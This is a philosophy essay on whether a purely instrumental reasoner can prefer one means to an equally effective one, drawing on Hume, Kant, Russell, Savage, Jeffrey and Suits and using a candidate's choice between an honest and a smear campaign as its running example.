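# Can a means–end reasoner have preferences over the means it uses?

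## What would it mean to prefer one means to another for its own sake?

Means–end reasoning, or instrumental reasoning, is working out how to get what one wants. Nearly everyone grants that acting rationally involves such reasoning, and a long tradition holds that it involves nothing else. David Hume gave the tradition its best-known line in 1740 when he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On this view, our desires set our goals, and we use reason to work out how to reach them. The economist Robert Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, traces modern economics directly back to Hume, though he doubts that Hume's idea is strong enough to support the theory of choice that economists now use.

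On the classical view in this tradition, a means is valuable only for what it brings about. If two means are equally likely to achieve an end, use the same resources and have the same side effects, there is no reason to prefer either. Yet people do care which means they use. A shopkeeper may refuse to lie about her goods even when a lie would sell more of them. Could a pure means–end reasoner, an agent that ranks actions only as ways to its ends, have a preference like hers, and would it be a mistake to have one? The answers depend on what the preference is, because "preferring a means" can mean several different things.

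### The basic concepts

An agent, in this literature, is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. An end is what an agent wants for its own sake in the situation under discussion. A means is an action or course of action the agent takes because she expects it to bring about an end. Although people ordinarily call a hammer a means, here the means is the hammering. "Bringing about" covers more than causing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts flicking a switch as a means to lighting a room, but also playing one measure as a means to playing the whole sonata, and registering for a conference as a means to attending it. A means needs only some chance of helping to bring about the end.

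Effectiveness is how well a means serves all of the agent's ends together. It depends on the chance of success, the resources the means uses, and any side effects on other things the agent wants, so a method that is sure to achieve one end may not be effective in this sense if it seriously damages the others.

Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, distinguishes outcomes from prospects. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent is taken to care about. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, imagines deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She begins with outcomes that mention only whether the boat suffers storm damage, then rejects them as hopelessly underspecified because she also cares how much money she will have. A prospect is the set of outcomes an action may lead to, together with either the state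 of the world in which each occurs or the probability of each. A year on the boat and a year at home offer different prospects.

To prefer one option to another is to judge it more desirable or more worth choosing. An agent who finds each at least as good as the other is indifferent. Utility is a number that represents how desirable the agent finds an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to measure it, using a choice of holidays as an example. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

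The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₘ·u(Oₘ)

Thoma gives the boat year a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and the year at home 100 either way. At even odds, the boat year has an expected utility of 0.5·200 + 0.5·20 = 110, so an agent who maximises expected utility chooses it over the year at home.

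### The candidate

Suppose a candidate wants to win an office. Winning has utility 1 for her and losing has utility 0. She can run an honest campaign, which gives her a 60% chance of winning, or a smear campaign, which gives her a 70% chance. The expected utility of the honest campaign is 0.6·1 + 0.4·0 = 0.6, and that of the smear campaign is 0.7. Because there are only two outcomes, any utilities that put winning above losing would rank the campaigns by their chances of success.

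In a second version of the case each campaign has a 65% chance, and both have an expected utility of 0.65. Here the classical view imposes what may be called the indifference condition: an agent must be indifferent between two means that offer the same prospect. (A purist could object that the campaigns might win in different circumstances, the smear on a low turnout, say, and the honest campaign on a high one. If prospects are lists of outcomes state by state, these two are then distinct. But expected utility depends only on the total probability of winning, so a candidate who maximises it and cares about nothing else will be indifferent all the same.)

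### Five ways to prefer the honest campaign

Suppose the candidate prefers the honest campaign. There are at least five different things that could make this true.

She may prefer the honest campaign because it has fewer drawbacks or better side effects. Suppose the smear would lose her some friends whether or not she won, and she puts this loss at 0.15 on the same scale. The smear's expected utility falls from 0.70 to 0.55, below the honest campaign's 0.60. In the first version of the case, any loss greater than 0.10 would make the honest campaign the better option, and in the second, any loss at all would. This preference over means is derived, because it rests wholly on a difference in what the means bring about. Such preferences are common in everyday choices. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a traveller for whom flying is the best way from London to Paris, but who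 may sensibly take a slower route that lets her visit friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who ought to take a job in Alaska and can fly there or sail free on a merchant ship. The flight costs more than the job would pay, so presumably she ought not to fly. Nobody disputes that a means–end reasoner can have such preferences, since it can reason about more than one end, and friends and money are among the things it wants.

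The other four are in dispute because each is supposed to remain even after we fix the agent's ends and what each action may lead to.

If costs and side effects also match in the second version, with 65% on each side, the candidate may still prefer the honest campaign, which would violate the indifference condition. Running the honest campaign does not show that she has this preference, because she has to run one campaign or the other, and a candidate with no preference might toss a coin. Tossing a coin fits the philosopher Joseph Raz's principle that an undefeated reason for an end gives the agent a reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of the plans that would help achieve it. The principle does not favour one plan over its equals.

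A small bonus helps to distinguish indifference from a preference for honesty. If the smear's chance rises from 65% to 65.1%, an indifferent candidate has a reason to switch to it, while one who prefers honesty may well stay where she is. The test is not perfect. Sugden describes a woman, Jane, who cannot say whether she prefers £10 for certain or a large prize that she wins only if a fair coin lands heads ten times running. She still cannot say when the £10 is replaced with £10.01, although she would happily take £10.01 over £10. Jane isn't indifferent, but she has no preference either, because her desires don't settle the question. So a candidate who ignores the bonus shows a preference for honesty only if she has a settled view of the two campaigns.

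The bonus can also do more than break ties. A candidate who runs an honest campaign with a 65% chance of winning, when a smear would give her 65.1%, has already given up some chance of winning. In the first version of the case, she prefers the honest campaign even though it lowers her chance by ten percentage points. We can measure how much honesty matters to her by raising the smear's chance of success until she wavers, though some candidates would not waver even at 100%. An agent can have the tie-breaking preference without the stronger one, but only if she considers honesty solely when the means are equally effective. Both are substantive preferences over means, since the first remains when everything the means bring about is held equal and the second outweighs a difference in effectiveness. The second kind might rest on a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for, on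 which the reason for an action is that it honours or respects something of value without helping to bring it about. A candidate who honours truthfulness by not lying need not think that her campaign will leave more truth in the world.

Someone may also prefer one way of spreading risk to another in pursuing her end. The candidate's problem is too simple to show this, because with one prize to win or lose, cautious and daring agents alike do best to take the higher chance. Thoma gives a richer case in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018). The Cookie Monster wants only cookies and likes them all the same. It can keep 40 cookies for certain or give them up for a coin toss that yields 100 or nothing. The toss offers 50 cookies on average, but Thoma finds it unclear which option serves a desire for cookies better. A party leader who wants only council seats could face the same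 choice between a safe campaign and a daring one. Whether a preference for the safe option is an attitude to means depends on whether prospects are only ways of getting good outcomes or are themselves among the things the agent wants. Thoma treats this as a question about the standard of instrumental rationality, her term for the attitudes that fix an agent's ends and against which its choices are judged.

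Finally, the candidate may keep to the honest campaign because she has already adopted it. She chose it in January, when both campaigns seemed equally likely to succeed, and she continues with it in March, when the smear has a 70% chance of success and the honest campaign 60%. If she continues because she has already paid for the posters and new ones would be expensive, her preference is again a derived one. The disputed case is the one in which switching would involve no loss, but she still gives weight to her earlier decision. This is a means-level commitment, a settled intention to use a particular means, which shapes her later reasoning. It may not be a preference, since she might rank the smear higher if she compared the campaigns afresh and still not run it. Intentions seem to differ from desires here. Way observes that there is nothing wrong with wanting both to finish a paper tonight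 and to see a film on its last showing, but that it would be irrational to intend both when there is time for only one.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

Those who deny that means–end reasoners have substantive preferences over means may be making either of two claims.

One view is that a pure means–end reasoner *cannot*, as a conceptual matter, have such a preference. Suppose an agent seems to prefer the honest campaign when both campaigns have a 65% chance of success. The campaigns may differ in something else they bring about, in which case the preference derives from that difference. Or the agent may want honest campaigning for its own sake, in which case honesty is one of its ends and the choice was not between mere means. On this view, these are the only two possibilities. The formula for expected utility has the same consequence, since its only inputs are the probabilities and utilities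 of outcomes, and two actions with the same inputs get the same expected utility.

Sugden shows that the restriction is fundamental to the theory Leonard Savage published in 1954, which economists still cite to justify their use of expected utility. Savage's theory requires that any assignment of consequences to states of the world count as an act someone could choose. The description of a consequence therefore cannot mention any property of the act that leads to it. "Holding office after an honest campaign" is ruled out because it cannot be a consequence of smearing an opponent. "Holding office" is allowed, but it describes the result of an honest campaign and a smear campaign equally well. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does not have this restriction, since its outcomes, as Thoma reports, entail the act that was performed.

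The other, normative claim is that an agent can have such a preference but *should not*. On this view, people often have such preferences and are irrational when they do. Hume allowed that a passion may be called unreasonable when it "chuses means insufficient for the design'd end", and Sugden extends this to any act that is not the best means to the ends the actor had in view. By that standard, a candidate who wants only to win is irrational if she chooses a 60% chance of winning over a 70% chance. But if an honest campaign and a smear campaign each give her a 65% chance, the honest one is as good a means as the other, and she can be faulted for preferring it only if the preference itself is irrational. Thoma describes the philosopher John Broome's "rational requirements of indifference", which forbid a strict preference between some outcomes even though the theory lists them separately.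 A requirement of this kind between winning honestly and winning by a smear would make the candidate's preference irrational.

A strict instrumentalist may hesitate to impose a rational requirement on preferences over means. Christoph Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines the doctrine as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. If a political candidate says that honest campaigning is one of her ends, an instrumentalist has no grounds to call her irrational. A normative claim about her preference therefore needs an independent way to tell what her ends are, and Fehige warns that the merit of instrumentalism depends on how rich a notion of an end one starts with. He proposes, roughly, that something is dear to a person if she would be pleased on picturing it fully. He recognizes that this includes too much, since a person may be thrilled by something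 just because she knows it is a means to what she cares about. The candidate's pleasure at the thought of a clean campaign therefore doesn't settle whether she wants it for its own sake.

The claim that an agent should not have such a preference is easily confused with the claim that she cannot, because theorists use expected utility both to judge choices and to interpret the agent who makes them. Many of them also hold that utilities are just a way of representing preferences that obey certain axioms. For these theorists, a candidate who strictly prefers one of two identical prospects both breaks a rule of rationality and has preferences that no utility function over winning and losing can describe.

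The claim that a pure means–end reasoner cannot prefer one means to an equally effective one is still separate from the claim that an agent should not. In a way they compete, because if the first is true, that reasoner has no such preference for a norm to forbid. One coherent description of a pure means–end reasoner with a substantive preference over means would refute "cannot". To refute "should not", someone would have to show that an agent with the preference does nothing wrong by its own standards. The fact that people choose this way refutes neither claim, since a defender of "cannot" can reply that people are not pure means–end reasoners, and a defender of "should not" can reply that people are often irrational.

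## Why does the classical view count only the effectiveness of means?

Defenders of the classical view usually appeal to Hume, and often to Kant and Bertrand Russell as well. All three distinguished choosing means from choosing ends, but on a close reading, probably none of them thought an agent must be indifferent between two equally effective means.

### What Hume, Kant and Russell held

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume sets out to prove that reason alone can never move us to act and can never oppose a passion. He says we use reasoning either to compare ideas, as in arithmetic, or to discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt, so even arithmetic matters to him only because it helps him work out effects. And causes and effects matter to us only if we already care about one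 or the other. When we expect pleasure from an object, we want it, and we come to want whatever we believe will produce it. We find those causes by reasoning, but the desire itself doesn't come from reasoning.

Hume says that he may will certain actions as a way of getting something he desires, but that this willing is "only secondary", because it rests on his belief that the actions will produce the thing. Once he finds the belief false, the actions "must become indifferent" to him. This resembles the classical view, but Hume is discussing actions that turn out not to be means at all. He does not consider a choice between two actions that would both work.

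Hume's account of error doesn't compare means either. He allows us to call a passion unreasonable in two cases: when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, and when we misjudge causes and so choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, the fault lies in the judgment rather than the passion. In all other cases, he writes, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion, even if someone prefers what they acknowledge to be their own lesser good to their greater. Suppose the candidate knows that either campaign would win her the office, and that the smear would be cheaper. If she runs the honest campaign anyway, she has made no mistake about causes and her means are sufficient, so Hume has no grounds in this section to call her unreasonable. Sugden adds the stricter standard, which demands the *best* means.

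Many philosophers go further and deny that Hume had any norm about means. On their reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, he thought that only beliefs, not desires, intentions or actions, can be reasonable or unreasonable, because only beliefs represent the world truly or falsely. Kieran Setiya is among those who dispute this reading. John Broome imagines someone who knows that his hotel is on fire, knows that he can escape only through the open window, and intends to live, yet sits singing on the windowsill until the flames reach him. If Hume did think that only beliefs can be unreasonable, he could not call this man unreasonable, because the man has no false beliefs. Yet the man is about as irrational in his choice of means as anyone could be.

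Hume would not have been surprised by a candidate who cares how she wins. His discussion of hunting shows that he knew people could care about the chase as well as the catch. In a later restatement of his view, he says that what people commonly call reason is a general and calm passion, so a candidate who feels that reason forbids the smear may simply have a calm passion against lying.

Kant is more explicit about means in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, now usually called the *Groundwork*). He describes "imperatives of skill", which are instructions for reaching an end, whether or not the end is rational or good. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are, Kant writes, "of equal value in this respect", since each serves its purpose perfectly. These imperatives are hypothetical, meaning that they command an action only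 as a means to something the agent wills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taking the law-school entrance test if you intend to go to law school. The command no longer applies if you give up that intention.

Kant's principle is that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as reason governs him, the "indispensably necessary" means in his power. Christine Korsgaard points out that he should have said the means the agent *believes* to be necessary, since it is not incoherent to neglect a means one has never heard of. If an honest campaign and a smear could each win the office, neither is indispensable, so the principle does not determine which the candidate should run or how the candidate should feel about the choice.

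If the smear is instead the only way to win, Kant's interpreters disagree about what reason requires. On the narrow reading, a candidate who wills the office must run the smear. On the wide reading, she must either run the smear or give up the office, so she can coherently withdraw from the race because she will not lie. Her view of the means then decides whether she keeps the end. The narrow reading also creates a problem for Kant, because he recognised categorical imperatives, which bind us whatever we want. If the moral law forbids the smear, reason would both require and forbid it. On either reading, Kant held the classical view of only one part of practical reason, and he thought that reason could also rule out a means however well it worked.

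Bertrand Russell (1954) gives the purest statement of the view in the preface to *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*. He says that reason is the choice of the right means to an end you wish to achieve, and "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". A traveller who wants to fly to New York has reason to board the plane for New York and not the one for Constantinople. Russell fully accepts Hume's line that reason is the slave of the passions, and thinks an aim is irrational only if it is impossible to achieve. The Count of Monte Cristo, for example, burns for revenge and goes straight to the right means.

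Russell's examples of choosing wrongly are all of means that fail, although "right means" could also suggest the most effective means. People board the wrong plane, or die running across a street because they could not stop to notice the traffic. He was answering critics who thought he overrated reason, and did not need to ask how someone should choose between two planes that both go to New York. In the book's introduction, he grants that moral rules distinguish legitimate from illegitimate means, but he explains that distinction in classical terms. He thinks we can settle a hard moral case, even in theory, only by finding the end that a kind of conduct serves and calling the conduct right when it promotes that end. On this view, an agent may reject a means on moral grounds as long as those grounds are some further end.

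Comparison between means is central to decision theory. In *Rational Powers in Action II*, a blog post about his book on instrumental rationality, Sergio Tenenbaum contrasts that theory with an older principle. The older principle links one thing an agent is doing to another, as when she is making batter for the sake of making a cake. Decision theorists replace the pursuit of an end with preference, a comparative attitude, and ask which option has the greatest expected utility. In Tenenbaum's example, he spaces out on the subway to work when he could have graded a paper or moved to a slightly better seat. The ride was faultless by the older principle, since it got him to work, but he fell short by decision theory's standard if either alternative had greater utility. An agent needs a rule for ties only if she ranks means against each other.

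### Four arguments for indifference

If the rule for ties doesn't come from Hume, Kant or Russell, it needs an argument. One starts from Hume's picture of means that attract us at second hand:

1. A means, as a means, has only the value it borrows from the ends it serves.
2. Two means that offer the same prospect serve the agent's ends equally well.
3. So the two means have equal value, and the agent should be indifferent between them.

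The first premise is plausible, and some odd cases support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the patient's pain. If she also gave Drug 2, it would neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would relieve the pain. Drug 2 would therefore help to cause the relief. Yet the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, because she should not do so even if the drawback were tiny. The reason for using a means depends on the difference it makes to the result, and the part it plays in producing the result adds nothing. How much reason an end gives for a means also seems to vary with the chance of success. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter invented Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission, but who is very unlikely to write the review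 even if he accepts. He seems to have less reason to accept than a colleague who would write it.

In a harder case, you have reason to improve your college's policy, but any change requires unanimous approval and one old don resists every change. Killing the don is a necessary means. Some people deny that you have even a weak reason to kill him. If they are right, a means does not automatically gain value from the end it serves, and whether it gains any depends partly on what the means is like. Joseph Raz and Mark Schroeder reply that there may well be such a reason, and that it sounds absurd to mention it only because the reasons against killing him vastly outweigh it. Their reply has critics, but it leaves the first premise defensible.

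The main problem with the argument is that its conclusion needs a further premise, that the agent values the two campaigns only as means to winning. Even if both derive the same value from winning, they are equal in value overall only if neither has any value of its own. An honest campaign is also a way of treating the voters, and the candidate may care about that. We can stipulate the premise for a pure means–end reasoner, but it has to be shown for anyone else.

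A defender of the classical view may try to get the missing premise from the meaning of the words:

1. Whatever an agent wants for its own sake is, by definition, one of her ends.
2. If the candidate prefers the honest campaign when both campaigns offer the same prospect of office, she wants honest campaigning for its own sake.
3. So honest campaigning is one of her ends, and her preference is not a preference between mere means.

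Russell sorted disputes in much this way. When slavery was a live controversy, its opponents argued that it was a wasteful method of production and its advocates denied this. Russell observes that wholehearted people on either side would not have changed their minds if the facts had gone against them. They were arguing for the benefit of the undecided public, who wanted cheap cotton goods and cared little about slave labour. For people whom the facts about waste could persuade, slavery was a question of means, and Russell holds that disputes about means raise no ethical issue. Someone who would oppose slavery however efficient it was must be disagreeing about something other than means. Russell also complains of a "preoccupation with means" that leads people to justify mathematics by its uses. He recalls a Russian professor whose class looked at him with pitying contempt when he dared to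 suggest that mathematics had some value besides improving machines. Anyone who agrees with the professor values mathematics as an end.

If we grant the second premise, the conclusion follows. But because the first premise is a definition, the classical claim becomes true by definition too, and it no longer rules anything out. After hearing the argument, the candidate still prefers the honest campaign at 65% each and runs it for the same reason as before. The argument changes only how we describe her preference. No choice of hers could count as evidence against the claim, because whenever effectiveness fails to explain a choice, the defender can infer another end. The argument gives some support to the view that a pure means–end reasoner *cannot* have a substantive preference over means, but none to the view that an agent *should not* have one. Sugden describes economists who knowingly accept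 a similar result. When they say that people are rational to the extent that their choices are consistent, they mean only that a theory can predict the choices, and they acknowledge that "rational" then has no real content.

The second premise is also open to question. If her rival withdrew and the candidate won unopposed, she would probably not run an honest campaign for its own sake. She cares about campaigning honestly only if she is going to campaign. This would be a strange end, because she would never set out to achieve it and it affects what she does only when she is pursuing something else. A defender could say that she really wants to avoid deceiving the voters, which she can do by staying at home. That may be true of this candidate, but a definition alone would not show that it is true of everyone.

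Another line of argument appeals to the modesty of instrumentalism, which is supposed to leave people's ends alone:

1. A theory of how to choose means must not tell agents what to care about.
2. To rate one of two equally effective means above the other would be to tell agents what to care about.
3. So the theory must rate the two means equally, and an agent who follows it will be indifferent between them.

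The first premise, which Tenenbaum calls the Toleration Constraint, is that a theory of instrumental rationality should prescribe only the efficient and coherent pursuit of what agents already care about. Thoma describes expected utility theory in similar terms. Even those who read the theory as a test of whether an agent's ends are coherent think it rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not prescribe any particular end.

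The second premise seems right as well. It is no business of an instrumentalist to recommend honesty. But "rate the two means equally" is ambiguous. It may mean that the theorist declines to rank them, and this does follow from the premises. Or it may mean that the theorist requires the agent to be indifferent, and this does not follow. If the theorist declines to rank the two campaigns, the candidate is free to rank them herself. (A road map that leaves out the scenery gives a driver no reason to stop caring about it.)

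The first premise actually counts against the requirement. Telling the candidate that she must be indifferent between an honest campaign and an equally effective smear is telling her not to care how she campaigns. If a theory of means must not tell agents what to care about, it presumably must not tell them what not to care about either, so it should not require indifference.

Defenders could reply that the requirement applies only to agents who have no end besides winning. But then it never applies to anyone who cares about honesty, and the reply reduces to the argument from definition. They could also say that the constraint protects ends but not mere attitudes to means. They would then need an independent way to tell the two apart, which neutrality was supposed to make unnecessary. Sugden applies Humean neutrality in the permissive way to regret. A person who regrets a losing bet compares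 what she has with what she would have had if she had not bet. On a Humean view, he says, regret is just another passion, and reason cannot condemn it. A dislike of smearing seems to deserve the same treatment from a Humean.

Tenenbaum himself uses the constraint against decision theory. He wants to read novels and to fulfill his professional duties, but these ends do not settle whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely fulfilled duties is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly more work. In his view, decision theorists who insist on a determinate answer are telling him what to care about.

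The argument with the most practical force is about cost:

1. An agent who passes over the more effective of two means can expect to get less of what she wants.
2. It is irrational knowingly to accept less of what one wants when one could have more.
3. So it is irrational to pass over the more effective means.

Suppose a hundred candidates can each run an honest campaign with a 60% chance of winning or a smear campaign with a 70% chance. About sixty will win if they all run honest campaigns, and about seventy if they all smear. If they want only office, choosing honest campaigns loses them about ten victories and gains them nothing. This seems a good argument against preferring the honest campaign, but it depends on a difference in effectiveness. When both campaigns have a 65% chance, a candidate who always picks the honest one will win as often as one who tosses a coin. A preference that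 only breaks ties doesn't reduce the chance of winning, so the argument doesn't support the indifference condition.

Even where there is a difference, the argument depends on what we count as "what she wants". If the candidate wants to campaign honestly, she accepts a lower chance of office in exchange for something else she wants. If we leave honesty off the list, the argument is sound only for people who do not care about honesty.

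Some decision theorists have reasons to qualify the second premise too. Lara Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* describes Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. You may take a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. You know that many people have faced the choice and that he has been right every time, so those who took one box left with $1 million and those who took both left with $1,000. Many philosophers still say that you should take both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way. When one-boxers point to their winnings, two-boxers reply that the predictor is in effect rewarding people for being irrational.

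Anyone who gives this reply cannot also hold that a person who predictably ends up with less must have chosen badly. Two-boxers would restate the premise as "it is irrational to do what *causes* you to get less." By that standard, the candidate who wants only office and runs the weaker campaign is still irrational. But people who follow the restated premise will not necessarily do well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet if both defect, both do worse than if they had cooperated. Sugden reports that a number of philosophers think the problem is general, and that someone who acts on the standard theory may satisfy her own preferences less well than if she had accepted some "irrational" principle.

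### How the formal theories build the view in

Decision theorists seldom argue for the indifference condition, because their frameworks usually supply it. We can state it in a weaker and a stronger form. Write *f(s)* for the outcome that act *f* leads to in state of the world *s*, and *f ~ g* for indifference between *f* and *g*. The weaker form is:

if *f(s) = g(s)* in every state *s*, then *f ~ g*.

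In the stronger form, *f ~ g* if every outcome has the same total probability under *f* as under *g*. This also covers two campaigns that would win at different turnouts, as long as each has a 65% chance of winning overall.

In Savage's theory, the weaker form follows from the definition of an act as a function from states to outcomes. Buchak uses Savage's example of a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing whether the egg is rotten. The act of breaking it is the function that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a thrown-away omelette if it is rotten. Whether the cook cracks the egg on the bowl or with a knife is part of the act only if it changes an outcome.

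Suppose that either of the candidate's campaigns will win if the economy is weak and lose if it is strong. Each campaign is then the function {weak economy → office; strong economy → no office}, so in Savage's theory they are one act, not two equally good acts. Saying that the candidate prefers the honest campaign would mean that she strictly prefers an act to itself, which is a contradiction. Her preference can't be stated in his theory, even as a violation of his axioms. The stronger form then follows from Savage's theorem. Anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, which depends only on how probable she thinks each outcome is.

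Savage's outcomes cannot mention the act that leads to them, though another part of his theory seems to support including the difference in the outcomes. He wanted outcomes to include everything that might matter to the agent. Thoma reports a rule from James Joyce, a philosopher of decision theory, that the description of an outcome is incomplete if the agent would prefer that outcome with some circumstance present to the same outcome without it. By this rule, "holding office" is an incomplete description for a candidate who cares about honesty.

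The reason for that ban, as Sugden explains it, is the way Savage measures utility. As with the holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, he compares an outcome for certain with a gamble between a better outcome and a worse one. For this to work in general, he must be free to attach any outcome to any state. But suppose that the outcomes include "office after an honest campaign" and "office after a smear". Then there has to be an act that gives the first if it rains on polling day and the second if it is dry. No candidate could run such a campaign, since she has to choose between honesty and smearing long before she knows the weather. (Broome thinks that a preference involving an impossible option of this kind can still make sense, as a judgment about which option would be better.)

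So if an agent cares about means, a follower of Savage cannot obey both instructions. Either the outcomes leave out something the agent cares about, or they mention the act. This limits which agents the theory can describe, but it isn't evidence that the others are irrational.

The theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 builds in the stronger form of the condition. An agent chooses between lotteries, and a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, which leaves out how those probabilities come about. As Buchak describes their main result, if the agent's preferences between lotteries obey certain axioms, she acts as if she were maximising the expected value of a utility function. This function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

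Suppose, for example, that the candidate faces a two-stage lottery. She first has to win her party's nomination, with a chance of 80%, and then the election, with a chance of 75%. Her chance of office is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so von Neumann and Morgenstern treat this route as equal to a single contest with a 60% chance. In general, they treat a chance α of getting a ticket that itself has a chance β of winning as equal to a single ticket with a chance αβ. Some candidates would dread waiting for two counts and others would enjoy it, but in the theory these feelings make no difference unless we treat them as part of the outcome.

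In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern ask whether a person might get some utility, positive or negative, from the mere act of taking a chance, which their calculation of expected values would leave out. They answer that within their axioms one cannot formulate a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction. They think the axiom about two-stage lotteries comes closest to excluding it, and they find that axiom plausible unless economists adopt a much more refined psychology than they then had. They conclude only that their theory cannot consistently represent the enjoyment of gambling, not that the enjoyment is irrational.

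Game theorists draw a game as a tree, with a branching point for each move. Each player receives a payoff at the end point they reach and nothing before it. A strategy specifies a move for every point at which the player might have to act. As Sugden notes, each player is supposed to treat her opponents' acts as if they were states of nature, so a strategy works very much like one of Savage's acts, in that it yields a payoff for anything the others may do.

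Suppose that in January the candidate chooses between the two campaigns. If she starts honestly, she can stay honest or switch to smearing in March, but if she starts by smearing, she cannot switch. Formally she has four strategies, because a strategy must specify a March move even if her January move means she will never make it. "Smear now, and stay honest in March if you started honestly" and "smear now, and switch in March if you started honestly" lead to the same end points whatever anyone else does. The *reduced normal form*, a table of strategies and payoffs without such duplicates, merges them. This is harmless because the candidate does exactly the same things under either strategy.

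A coarser version, which merges any strategies that give every player the same payoffs whatever the others do, is less harmless. Suppose the theorist assigns a candidate 1 for victory and 0 for defeat, and an honest campaign would win in exactly the cases in which a smear would. The two campaigns then become a single strategy if the candidate's rivals don't mind which one beats them either. The theorist could keep them separate by assigning 1 to an honest victory and 0.9 to a dishonest one, since only one path leads to each end point of the tree. She applies the classical view when she decides to assign payoffs for results alone. Peter Hammond later based an argument for expected utility on a related principle, that only the consequences in a decision tree should guide choice.

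Richard Jeffrey set things up differently. He objected to Savage's separation of acts, states and outcomes, and treated all three as propositions, which the agent can find more or less probable and more or less desirable. Buchak explains that he thought of preferences as preferences between items of news. The candidate can ask whether she would rather learn that she will run an honest campaign or that she will run a smear, just as she can ask whether she would rather learn that the economy will be weak or strong. The difference is that she can make the news about her campaign herself. Jeffrey's agent maximises:

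V(A) = p(S₁|A)·u(S₁ & A) + … + p(Sₙ|A)·u(Sₙ & A)

Here p(S|A) is the probability of state S given that she performs act A. Utility is assigned to "S & A", the state *together with* the act. Suppose our candidate assigns utility 1 to an honest victory, 0.9 to a dishonest victory, 0.1 to an honest defeat and 0 to a dishonest defeat. If each campaign has a 65% chance of winning, the honest one has an expected utility of 0.65·1 + 0.35·0.1 = 0.685, and the smear has 0.65·0.9 + 0.35·0 = 0.585. If the honest campaign has a 60% chance and the smear 70%, the honest one still has the higher expected utility, 0.64 to 0.63. With the honest campaign at 60%, she would prefer the smear if its chance of winning rose above about 71%.

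She does not violate the indifference condition, which never applies because every outcome includes the act, so two different acts never offer the same prospect. Jeffrey's theory also allows for the classical agent, who gives the same utility to winning by either route and therefore values both campaigns at 0.65, but it does not require anyone to be like her.

Critics also object that Jeffrey's agent can value an act highly merely because it is a *sign* of something good, which leads her to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Someone who accepts this objection can still care about means. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replaced the conditional probability in the formula with the probability that S *would* happen if the agent were to do A. Their agent takes both boxes, but she can still prefer to win honestly, because the utility of "S & A" is unchanged in Buchak's statement of their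 theory. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi each object that we cannot assign probabilities to acts under our own control, but Buchak thinks it is clear that we can assign utilities to them.

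## Can ends be settled without regard to the means?

Savage, von Neumann and Morgenstern all describe an agent who already knows how much she wants each outcome and only has to choose an act. Even Jeffrey, who lets her care about the act itself, gives her a full set of utilities before she starts to deliberate. Several philosophers think this gets the order wrong. People often work out what they want by considering what they would have to do to get it, and sometimes they want something only because of what getting it involves. If so, we can't always hold an agent's end fixed while we compare the ways of reaching it.

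Games are the obvious place to start, because players seem to choose worse means on purpose.

### Golf

Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, defines game-playing by four elements, and he kept the definition in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978). The first is a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, which in golf is getting a ball into a hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from *ludus*, the Latin for game. The second is the means that players are permitted to use to reach the goal. The third is the rules, which forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. The fourth is what Suits calls the lusory attitude, which is accepting the rules just because accepting them makes the activity possible. His shorter version, which he admits is only roughly accurate, is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt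 to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Games are a problem for the classical view because of the player's attitude. People often turn down efficient means, but usually because of the drawbacks. Suits's example is cutting off your head to cure a toothache. A runner could cut across the infield without harm, but she stays on the track because there is a rule, and she is glad of the rule. Suits imagines Smith, who wants to get from A to C to hear a concert and resents a rule against going through B. Smith asks Jones, who is also on his way to C, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he has no particular interest in being at C. He wants to get from A to C without going through B, and to do it before Robinson does.

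A golfer seems to prefer a bad way of getting a ball into a hole to a good one, and side effects don't explain why, so this looks like a substantive preference over means. Jones's answer contains the classical reply, which Suits (1967) had worked out for golf in *What Is a Game?*. The golfer's end is to get the ball into the holes in as few strokes as possible, and a stroke is a swing with a club. Using her hand is not a more efficient means to that end, because the end includes using a club. Once she has this end, she pursues it as efficiently as she can. Likewise, if another poker player repays you a hundred dollars during the game, or you hit him on the head and take his money, you have more money but you haven't won at poker.

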